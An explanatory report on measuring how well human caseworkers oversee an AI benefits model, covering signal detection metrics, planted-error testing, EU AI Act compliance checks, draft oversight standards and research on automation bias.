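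Sending people fewer requests doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In Yan's experiment, one group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but the share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran.

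Yan compared whole designs, so the smaller number of requests may not have caused the difference. Going from 18 requests to 11 is also a much smaller change than going from 720 to three. The screening model has already refused the three requests that remain at OpenAI, which might make people take them more seriously. OpenAI has not published how well its users answer them.

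## How a reviewer's performance is measured

The benefits office can't tell from a 10% override rate whether its caseworkers overrode the right suggestions. To find out, it needs a set of claims for which it knows the correct decision. It can then count how often each caseworker overrides wrong suggestions and how often they override correct ones.

### Overrides as signal detection

Signal detection theory analyses decisions in which someone has to pick out a signal, such as a tumour on a scan, from noise that can look like it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who oversee AI. The signal is then a wrong suggestion and the response is an override, which gives four possible outcomes:

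| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong suggestion | Hit | Miss |
| Correct suggestion | False override | Correct acceptance |

Three rates follow from these counts:

- hit rate H = hits / wrong suggestions
- miss rate m = misses / wrong suggestions = 1 − H
- false-override rate f = false overrides / correct suggestions

The theory assumes that each file gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that the suggestion is wrong. Wrong suggestions produce more of this evidence on average, but some correct ones look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. In the simplest version, the evidence follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for correct suggestions and one for wrong ones. The reviewer overrides when the evidence passes a personal threshold, called the criterion (c). Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves,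 measured in standard deviations. The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(f)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 overrides wrong and correct suggestions equally often, so they can't tell the two apart. A reviewer with a high c overrides only on strong evidence.

Measuring d′ and c separately helps show what has gone wrong. If the payslips are missing from the file, caseworkers have less evidence and d′ falls. If a manager has to sign every override, caseworkers may see the errors just as well but let more of them pass, which raises c and lowers both hits and false overrides. Better files wouldn't fix this second problem, which also appeared in the experiment on company emissions figures when people had to type in a replacement for each figure they rejected.

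The hit rate still combines noticing an error with acting on it. The office could separate the two by asking caseworkers, in confidence, how likely they think each suggestion is to be wrong. If a caseworker accepts an incorrect suggestion despite rating it as probably wrong, they suspected the error but didn't act on it.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose two reviewers each check the same 1,000 claims, and the model is wrong about 100 of them. Reviewer A overrides 60 wrong suggestions and 45 correct ones. Reviewer B also overrides 105 suggestions but picks them at random, so B's figures are averages.

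| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Wrong suggestions overridden | 60 of 100 | 10.5 of 100 |
| Correct suggestions overridden | 45 of 900 | 94.5 of 900 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.9 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 85 (8.5%) | 184 (18.4%) |

For reviewer A, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 1.9 and c is about 0.7. A claim has only two possible outcomes, so overriding a correct suggestion always creates an error. A misses 40 errors and adds 45. Without any review, 10% of decisions would be wrong, so A slightly lowers the error rate and B raises it a lot, even though their override rates in the office's log are identical.

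High sensitivity doesn't guarantee a good result either. If A became more suspicious and lowered c to 0 while d′ stayed the same, A would catch 83 errors instead of 60 but would also override 154 correct suggestions. In total, 17.1% of decisions would be wrong, nearly as many as with B.

If all errors are equally bad and a share p of the suggestions is wrong, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′.

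For A this is about 1.16. A would then override only 42 wrong suggestions and 16 correct ones, and 7.4% of decisions would be wrong. If misses are worse than false overrides, the reviewer should override on weaker evidence. If they are nine times as bad, the best c in this example is 0, so the suspicious version of A would be right. An office therefore can't tell a caseworker how readily to override until it has decided how bad each kind of error is.

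These formulas are unreliable when there are few cases. A caseworker who catches all of 10 wrong suggestions has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of overrides and 1 to the number of cases, which gives 10.5/11, or 95%.

### What to compare the result with

The EDPS defines effective oversight as involvement that has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Showing such an impact requires comparing the system alone, the person alone and the two together, either on the same cases or on cases assigned at random.

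The office can measure the system-alone result without participants by scoring the unreviewed suggestions. Measuring the person-alone result takes more work but can change the conclusion. If caseworkers without the model err on 15% of claims, reviewer A's 8.5% error rate is better than either the model or the caseworkers would achieve alone. If caseworkers err on only 6%, A's review still improves on the model, but the office would make fewer mistakes by switching the model off.

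The office can't work out how well a reviewer and an AI perform together from how well each performs alone. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people's ability to work with AI was a distinct trait from their ability to work alone. It also cites a study in which an AI's accuracy didn't predict the accuracy of people using it.

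Researchers designing tests for job candidates who may use an AI worry mainly that the score will measure the AI. They call the success rate of someone who just hands in the AI's answer the "AI floor". If the floor is g and a person's chance of success is P, a test question gives only 1 − g/P times as much information about the person as it would without the floor. In the benefits office, someone who accepts every suggestion is right on 90% of claims, and reviewer A is right on 91.5%. If we treat each claim as a test question, more than 98% of the information about A is lost. The floor is zero on claims where the suggestion is wrong, because accepting it always fails, which is a good reason to report the hit rate separately from overall accuracy.

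A group without AI can also reveal changes that accuracy hides. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. One group worked unaided, three saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and one could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before reporting a theme, and their criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the unaided group's. (A hit in this experiment meant spotting a theme, not overriding the AI.)

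Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", which seems too strong. The baseline criterion was 1.16, so people started out quite reluctant to report a theme. A lower threshold might have been an improvement, depending on how much harm each kind of error does. Still, a test that recorded only accuracy, or had no unaided group, would not have detected the shift.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

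Appropriate reliance means accepting correct suggestions and overriding wrong ones. The rates m and f measure failures in each direction using only the final decisions. If reviewers also record an answer before they see the suggestion, testers can measure how the suggestion changed their minds:

- Relative AI reliance is how often reviewers switch to the suggestion when they were wrong at first and the suggestion is right.
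- Relative self-reliance is how often reviewers keep their answer when they were right at first and the suggestion is wrong.

In the earlier example, a caseworker working alone is right on 80% of claims and a model is right on 90%. Out of 1,000 claims, only the model is right on 180 and only the caseworker on 80. Suppose the caseworker switches to the model's answer on 126 of the 180 claims (70%) and on 48 of the 80 (60%). The similar rates indicate poor discrimination between the model's right and wrong answers. Pooling all the disagreements would give only the overall switching rate of 67%, which doesn't show how well the caseworker discriminated.

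This caseworker ends up with 122 errors, compared with 100 for the model alone. The 122 errors are 54 failures to switch, 48 harmful switches and 20 claims on which the caseworker and the model were both wrong from the start. Neither reliance measure counts those last 20, although they harm claimants just as much. Asking caseworkers for an answer before showing them the suggestion also changes the task, so the results may not apply to an office where they see the suggestion immediately.

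Questionnaires are a weak substitute for these measures because people's answers may not match their behavior. The radiologists, for example, rated AI advice as worse but followed it just the same. Questionnaires are still common. Peh and colleagues cite a review of 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which tested performance.

Time on task is easy to record, and a very short time can show that a proper check was impossible, as with Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim. But a long review doesn't prove that a check took place, because the reviewer may have stopped to take a phone call. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, while those who saw a bare recommendation took 28.9, with no significant difference in accuracy. It is more informative to compare how long a caseworker spends on similar claims when the suggestion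 is correct and when it is wrong. Someone who regularly spends longer on the wrong suggestions has probably noticed something, even if they end up accepting them.

Eye tracking can show whether a caseworker looked at the payslips and for how long, but not whether they compared the income with the legal limit. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Someone whose mind is wandering may still be looking at the page.

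Eye tracking is more useful for explaining an existing result. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for rare letters among similar ones. People missed fewer of the rare letters when the researchers added extra targets and gave feedback afterwards. Eye tracking showed that people's gaze had shifted towards features of the most frequently added targets, but that they had not inspected more items.

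### Why testers plant errors

At a 10% error rate, the office finds wrong suggestions fairly quickly. If the model were wrong on only 1% of claims, the office would need about 10,000 claims to find 100 wrong suggestions, and somebody would have to decide all 10,000 again to identify them.

Even 100 wrong suggestions give a rough answer. The 95% margin of error for a hit rate measured on n of them is about

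1.96 × √(H(1 − H)/n).

For a hit rate of 60% on 100 wrong suggestions, the margin of error is 9.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be from about 50% to 70%. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 370 wrong suggestions, or 37,000 claims. Those totals are for the whole team, and each caseworker would see only a fraction of the claims.

Planting errors avoids both problems, because the tester chooses how many there are and knows the right answers. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, in which X-ray machines add stored pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it applied in January 2020, barred the system from giving screeners any sign that a planted image was coming. It also required the system to tell screeners afterwards whether they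 had caught the image, and to store each screener's results for at least 12 months.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed nearly 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The screening machines had added them to 2.9% of bag images. The airport needed about 100 planted images per person to sort screeners roughly into better and worse performers. With that many images, the scores had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance.

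Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, if a low score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

so going from 0.7 to 0.9 takes almost four times as many images. In the first half-year this meant 357 images per screener. By the last it meant 728, because most screeners were now catching nearly everything and their scores had become hard to tell apart. Nobody had seen that many. A benefits office that planted a handful of errors could learn something about its caseworkers as a group, but it would have little basis for disciplining one of them.

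Screeners' scores on planted images predicted how well they found real objects. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item. But screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images, so the scores are better for ranking screeners than for predicting how many real weapons they'll find.

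One likely reason is that many planted images look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. About 34% had visible faults, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% for those added to bags.

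The benefits office could make a similar mistake by taking easy claims and reversing the model's correct suggestions. It would do better to reuse the model's real errors, such as those senior staff found when they decided a random sample of claims blind. Successful appeals are another source, though they leave out everyone who didn't appeal.

The office also has to include suggestions it knows are correct, because a reviewer who rejected every suggestion would get a perfect score on hit rate alone. The airport's system recorded hits and misses but gave no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. Buser and colleagues therefore couldn't calculate d′.

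### How planting affects reviewers and real cases

Planting errors makes errors more common, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe measured this in breast-cancer screening (*If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, 2013). Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work, which raised the share with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the hospital's 14 participating radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

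| | Missed cancers | Healthy cases flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

In the laboratory, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. By the formulas above, the criterion fell from about 0.2 in the clinic to −0.3 in the laboratory. This matches the pattern that Cox (2026) describes as typical in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, in which people report fewer real targets and raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. Sensitivity also seems to have been higher in the laboratory (a d′ of about 1.8 against 1.4), but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. The two settings differed in other ways, although Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

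If the benefits office tested caseworkers on a batch in which half of the suggestions were wrong, it would therefore probably overestimate how many errors they catch on an ordinary day. Planting fewer errors is more realistic but slower. With a natural error rate of 1%, if the office planted errors in 3% of all claims, it would reach 100 planted errors after about 3,300 claims, but caseworkers would see wrong suggestions about four times as often as usual. If it planted errors in only 1% of claims, caseworkers would see wrong suggestions about twice as often as usual. The test would again take 10,000 claims, but the office would not have to decide them all a second time.

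Feedback also changes reviewers. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones, so it may not extend much to other types of target. If the office plants only errors about foreign income, caseworkers may get good at finding those and no better at finding misread disability rules. The measured hit rate then describes only how well staff find foreign-income errors when they know they are being tested. Reviewers may also come to think of errors as tests. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contained no planted image.

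A planted error must not harm anyone. An airport screener who catches a planted weapon has to inspect the bag again without it, because the passenger may be carrying a real one. Evans and colleagues gave their test mammograms invented names and numbers and blocked them from becoming official results. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report.

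The benefits office could likewise use closed claims under invented names and stop the decisions before any letter or payment goes out. It should also keep these claims out of the retraining data. Reviewing 100 planted claims at ten minutes each would still take nearly 17 hours that caseworkers could have spent on real ones.

### When there is no agreed right answer

All of these measures require knowing which suggestions are wrong. When experts disagree, a tester can have several of them judge each case independently and keep only the cases they agree on. That probably makes the test too easy, because it removes the disputed cases that reviewers struggle with most.

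Fairness is harder to assess, because people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a result is fair. Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue that signal detection can also cover unfair outputs, but only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out that no system can satisfy all definitions of fairness at once.

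Suppose 400 of 500 claimants in one group are eligible, and 250 of 500 in another. A model that makes no mistakes refuses 20% of the first group and 50% of the second. This is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but unfair if it means equal refusal rates. To refuse 35% of each group, caseworkers would have to override 75 correct grants in the first group and 75 correct refusals in the second. All 150 overrides would count as hits if the standard is equal refusal rates, and as false overrides if it is equal error rates.

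When the law sets the eligibility rules for a benefit, few people would want equal refusal rates across groups, but hiring usually has no such rules. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) imagine a provider whose fairness test sets minimum selection rates for minority applicants. They ask whether the employer's overseer would have to apply the same test. If the overseer may use a different standard, it becomes difficult to show that automation bias influenced a decision.

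Even with an agreed standard, unfairness often isn't visible in a single file. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 2% of eligible people in one group and 6% in another. Each wrongful refusal looks like an ordinary mistake, and the office would need about 375 eligible claimants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A caseworker who handles one claim at a time can't be expected to notice it. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat group fairness as a matter for longer-term oversight. The people doing that work should be tested on whether they notice a pattern planted in a month of results.

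The office can still run one fairness test on individual caseworkers. It can prepare two copies of a claim that differ only in the claimant's nationality, attach the same suggested refusal to both, and give each copy to a different randomly chosen half of the caseworkers. If they override the refusal more often for one nationality, nationality has affected the review. The office doesn't need to know whether the claim deserved a grant. The test won't detect unfairness that arises from other details in the file, such as an address or a gap in employment.

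## How compliance with oversight rules is tested

The AI Act requires that people can oversee the system effectively, but it does not expressly require the benefits office to plant errors or calculate its caseworkers' miss rate. Somebody has to decide what counts as proof of effective oversight. An inspector could ask for documents, or could watch what caseworkers do with suggestions the inspector knows are wrong.

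### Checklists and tests with real overseers

In their 2025 paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues place checklists at one end of a scale of testing methods. A checklist turns Article 14 of the EU AI Act into items for an auditor to tick. One sample item is that the overseer "has been made aware of their tendency to overtrust outputs of AI-based systems". Others cover training and a stop button.

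The office could truthfully tick the first item after sending every caseworker a one-page notice about automation bias, even if the caseworkers went on to accept 80 of the 100 wrong suggestions. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial would also have met it, although they still over-relied on ChatGPT's advice after their training. Cigna would have met an item on the power to override, because its doctors had that power, but they denied claims too fast to check them.

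More specific items would catch more problems. An auditor could ask how long caseworkers spend on a file, or how often they open the payslips before accepting a refusal. But Langer and colleagues point out that such a list has no clear stopping point, since it could also cover the skills an overseer needs or the longest permissible shift. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check, and whether signs of a problem should trigger a new one.

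The other end of the scale is an empirical test, in which real overseers monitor the system for a set time and testers record whether the overseers notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Testers can also compare several designs, for example by giving each group of overseers a different kind of explanation.

Testing human oversight through a study is expensive. People trained in psychology or human-computer interaction have to plan the study and interpret the results, which may not apply to another workplace. A provider or deployer might have to repeat the study after a system update or a change of staff, and choosing between designs can take several studies.

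For a large office, the caseworkers' time is probably not the main burden of the test. Reviewing 100 planted claims takes about 17 hours, so repeating the test after each quarterly retraining would take about 67 hours a year. An office that handles 1,000 claims a month at ten minutes each already spends 2,000 hours a year on reviews, so the test would add about 3%. But for a small firm that hires five people a year, 100 planted applications might be more than its only recruiter normally sees.

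Langer and colleagues worry that small businesses without a compliance department will avoid AI because they can't tell whether they are complying. They also worry that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation justifies it in hindsight.

They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test if the results aren't clear enough. This would save money, but it would miss cases where the checklist result is clear but misleading, as it is for the office that sent round a notice. It would be better to require a test wherever a wrong decision does serious harm, or when the logs contain a warning sign such as files that caseworkers closed within seconds.

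### The draft European standard

Technical standards could settle some of this. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one published in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, notes that only harmonised standards carry this presumption.

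The draft on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute (DIN) sells it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) for at least €105.20. The contents list is free, but it gives only the topics of the clauses, not their requirements.

The draft names three categories of oversight measures: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. As these terms are ordinarily understood, the benefits office would have all three if a senior caseworker rechecked last month's refusals, an alert sent unusual claims to a person, and an analyst watched the refusal rate throughout the day. The draft's definitions may be narrower.

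Separate clauses cover the functions a person needs to disregard, override or reverse an output, or to bring the system to a safe state. Other headings concern the time available to react, overload, and situations where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. For remote biometric identification, a clause on keeping the manual reviewers independent could settle whether the second reviewer may see the first one's answer.

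Two clauses cover automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. Article 14 mentions only awareness, so the testing clause goes beyond its wording. The testing clause is less than a page long, because both clauses and the start of the next topic are on page 21. Its heading doesn't show whether the test involves real overseers, who runs it or whether there is a pass mark. No heading mentions the opposite problem of people rejecting correct outputs.

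According to DIN, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service ("providers" under the Act). One part covers measures that deployers carry out, and it includes a clause on limits to residual risk.

The public enquiry in Germany ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026. DIN's page for the draft gives no outcome. Two weeks after the enquiry closed, the European Parliament briefing listed only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, and described the rest as still in development.

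The quality-management standard suggests a rough timetable for the oversight standard. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the quality-management standard's public enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 without the required level of approval. The standard still came out in October, about nine months later. At the same pace, the oversight standard would appear in mid-2027, a few months before the Act's duties start to apply to the benefits office's model in December.

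To get delayed AI standards out sooner, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and to address any comments in the next version. If this applies to the oversight draft, a flaw that someone spots in the testing clause could remain in the first edition. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in the development of these standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). That seems reasonable, because a welfare charity has to pay to find out what the clause on automation bias requires.

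ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology* (2025), an international guide to human oversight for all types of organisation, is also unfinished. The German and Serbian standards institutes list it as a draft. The draft dates from November 2025, and the German enquiry on it closed on 16 February 2026. Even a final version would not give a provider the presumption of conformity unless the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard.

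### Who tests, and when

The software company that provides the model tests compliance first. Before selling the model, it has to set up a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, expects providers to ensure compliance in these two ways. For a benefits model, the company carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. It could recruit experienced caseworkers and test them with planted errors, but they wouldn't be working under the office's deadlines or managers.

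Only the office can easily test its own caseworkers under normal conditions. Article 26 doesn't expressly require it to, but the office must follow the provider's instructions for use, and the provider could include a yearly test with planted errors in them. Providers have little commercial reason to add this burden, though, unless a standard or a customer requires it.

An inspector from the market surveillance authority usually arrives later, perhaps after a complaint, and works from records. Useful records would include when the suggestion appeared, when the caseworker opened the payslips, and when and how the caseworker decided. The inspector could use them to find reviews that were too short to be real, but not to tell which suggestions were wrong. For that, the inspector would need someone to decide a sample of the claims again.

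The inspector may find that the relevant logs no longer exist. If the office keeps them only for the six-month minimum, it might have nothing from May by December. The logs may also not record when a caseworker opens a file, in which case nobody can distinguish a quick check from no check at all. A companion draft on logging, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for enquiry in May 2026.

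A provider can avoid the oversight requirements for a system on the Annex III list by deciding that it meets one of the Act's exceptions and so isn't high-risk. No authority checks this decision in advance. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticises the exception that relies on "proper human review", because the Act sets no standard for the reviewer's role and no way to verify it. A provider could therefore use this exception by simply assuming that the review works.

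### Who is responsible for automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier, who wrote that paper, also argue that the Act misplaces the duty concerning automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. But the research reviewed in the paper links the bias to tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty and whether people have to answer for their decisions, as well as to screen design. The software company controls the screen and the instructions, while the office decides how many claims a caseworker handles in a day, who gets the job and what happens to someone who makes a mistake.

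They interpret the "necessary" competence, training and support in Article 26 in light of Article 14, and conclude that deployers must share the duty as far as they control the causes. This reading is plausible, but no court has tested it because the duties don't apply yet.

Under this wording, a provider could also just add a warning to the manual and claim to have enabled awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a measure that changes nobody's behaviour should not be enough. They suggest that automation bias, if it occurs, could itself be evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty.

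Counting accepted wrong suggestions as evidence against an organisation goes too far unless someone also sets a tolerable rate. Reviewers accepted some wrong suggestions in every experiment where researchers planted them, so almost every organisation would be implicated. Laux and Ruschemeier admit that automation bias is hard to prove. One bad decision rarely shows it, and re-enacting the oversight as an experiment would probably cost too much for a court case. They expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions, for instance by checking time stamps for signs of inattention.

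An inspector could avoid much of this difficulty by asking for the miss rate, which is the share of wrong suggestions that caseworkers accept. If they accept 80 of 100 wrong suggestions, the oversight is failing, whether the cause is automation bias, missing payslips or fear of a manager.

Focusing on automation bias alone could also do harm. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may push people to override too often, for example by displaying warnings that the system may be unreliable, while the deployer and the people affected bear the consequences. Suppose such warnings lead the office's caseworkers to catch 40 wrong suggestions instead of 20, but also to override 50 correct ones instead of none. Wrong decisions would rise from 80 to 110, but a test that counted only accepted errors would show an improvement, from 80 to 60.

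They propose that the harmonised standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Ideally, they would have each oversight arrangement tested empirically, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require this for every high-risk system. As a fallback, they propose a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. It could include workload, which a checklist copied from Article 14 would omit.

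### When human involvement counts as meaningful

Data-protection law asks a related question, which is whether a person took part in the decision enough for it not to be "solely" automated. The regulators and courts that have addressed this look at different things:

| Source | What it asks | Evidence the benefits office could offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European data-protection authorities' 2018 guidelines | Could the reviewer change the decision, and did they consider all the relevant data? | Job descriptions, records of opened files |
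| Court of Justice, SCHUFA ruling | Did the decision draw strongly on the automated output? | How caseworkers used the suggestion and the rest of the file |
| EDPS guidance, 2025 | Does the involvement improve outcomes? | Error rates with and without review |
| California's privacy regulator | Does the reviewer understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have authority to decide? | Training records, notes on each decision |

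The EDPS's test is about effective oversight in general, while the others help determine whether particular rules on automated decisions apply. An office could pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose its caseworkers read every file carefully but catch only 20 of the 100 wrong suggestions and override 30 correct ones. The office would probably meet the 2018 guidelines and the Californian definition, because its caseworkers considered the data and had the authority to decide. But it would fail the EDPS's test, because their review raised the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 110.

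Suppose reviewers open only the 100 files with foreign income, catch 60 errors there without overriding any correct suggestion, and accept the suggestions for the other 900 claimants unread. Outcomes improve a great deal, but nobody considered those 900 claimants' data, and each of them could argue that the decision was solely automated. An average across all claims doesn't settle this, because the right under Article 22 of the GDPR belongs to each person.

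The EU's data-protection authorities have suggested that qualified human oversight under the AI Act could help ensure respect for the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that a decision can still be solely automated even when the Act's oversight rules are met. In SCHUFA the Court looked at the whole process of granting a loan, whereas the AI Act's duties concern how the provider and deployer set things up. Laux and Ruschemeier add that an outsider can hardly ever prove that a human really made a decision. The office should therefore keep evidence about individual files as well as test results for the team.

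### Documenting oversight and validating it

The Dagstuhl paper by Gaube and colleagues includes a template for recording who oversees what. The first part describes the task, the AI system, its users and the organisation around them. The second covers the overseers, their tools, their authority and the rules they follow. The third describes how the overseers monitor the system, assess risks, make decisions and intervene. An organisation completes the second and third parts separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight.

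For the benefits office, the real-time part would list the caseworkers, the evidence on their screens and the point at which they should override. The systemic part would list the analyst who compares refusals across groups and how often they do so. If nobody can say who receives the analyst's findings, that entry stays blank, showing a problem that would be missed by asking only whether oversight "exists".

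Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it revealed that two people officially shared the oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. This finding is useful, but the people who designed the template also evaluated it, and they didn't measure whether organisations that complete it catch more errors. Detailed answers also required expertise in the task, the technology and AI governance, which a small organisation may not have.

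The conditions for successful oversight could help explain a bad test result. Overseers need to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need to be able to act, and a workable intervention has to be available. If an office's caseworkers miss 70 of 100 planted errors, the office can check these conditions in turn, starting with whether the files included the relevant payslips.

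A framework from the drug industry makes testing the reviewer part of approving the system. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, set out how to validate AI agents used in developing medicines, for example to choose hospitals for a clinical trial. Most of them work at the drug company AstraZeneca, the clinical-research company IQVIA or the chipmaker Nvidia. They drew on 113 documents and interviews with 18 specialists, and applied the framework to four kinds of work.

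Under VITAL, a company first assesses how risky the use is without any safeguards. It considers how much the agent can do alone, whether its actions are reversible, how transparent they are and how they could affect patients. The assessment covers everything the agent could plausibly reach if a control failed, including actions that the official workflow forbids. Human review doesn't lower this initial rating. The company must specify the review as a control and validate it as part of the workflow before it estimates the remaining risk.

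In the benefits office, there would be 100 wrong suggestions per 1,000 claims before the caseworkers' review. With a measured miss rate of 80%, 80 errors would remain after review, plus any correct suggestions that the caseworkers override. A manager who assumed that the caseworkers catch everything would expect no errors.

VITAL also requires the company to define in advance which changes trigger a new validation. For the office, these might include a retrained model, a new benefit rule or a cut in the time allowed per file. Burugupalli and colleagues list ineffective human review among the failures that a plausible final output can hide. They have not yet shown that different assessors using the framework would reach the same conclusions about the same system, and they call for research on this.

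## What makes human review work better, and when to replace it

Suppose the benefits office plants errors and finds that its caseworkers accept 80% of the wrong suggestions. It could change the screen, the training, the caseload or the order of the work, but it first needs some idea of what the caseworkers lack. A better explanation won't help someone whose manager blocks every override.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

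Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that people who oversee a system can reliably reduce its risks only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: they can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an override that managers always ignore.
- Epistemic access: they know enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
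- Self-control: they can decide on any available action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or so bored that their mind wanders, may lack this.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and anyone who also has fitting intentions is effective. A caseworker who never receives the payslips therefore can't do the job properly and doesn't deserve the blame when it goes wrong.

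The conditions are better for diagnosing why oversight failed than for certifying that it works. Their definitions use words like "sufficient" and "fitting", which Sterz and colleagues left vague on purpose because a factory robot and a hiring tool have different requirements. An inspector using these conditions would probably have passed the doctors who accepted ChatGPT's wrong diagnoses, since they had medical training, over 12 minutes per case and complete freedom to disagree.

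### Judging before seeing the suggestion

A judge who sees a high risk score before reading the file tends to notice the facts that fit the score. Forming a judgment before seeing the score should prevent this. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case before their final decision partly reduced the effect, although people liked the system less.

In the heart-sound experiment, however, the group that judged before seeing the model's suggestion did no better, because some listeners then gave up correct answers. This suggests keeping the reviewer's first answer and having someone else settle any disagreement with the model.

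The earlier caseworker is right on 80% of claims and the model on 90%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 claims, they disagree on 260 and are both wrong on 20. When the caseworker settled the disagreements alone, 122 decisions were wrong. If a senior colleague settles them and is right 90% of the time, 46 are wrong. The colleague mustn't know which answer came from the model, and the office has to pay for 1,000 unaided decisions by the caseworker plus 260 by the colleague. The colleague's 90% is an invented figure, so an office would have to measure how often its own senior staff are right on these disagreements.

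### Warnings, nudges and confidence displays

A nudge changes how people see a choice without removing any of the options. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested one on 72 physicians with training in AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

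A randomly chosen control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, meant to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second was a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

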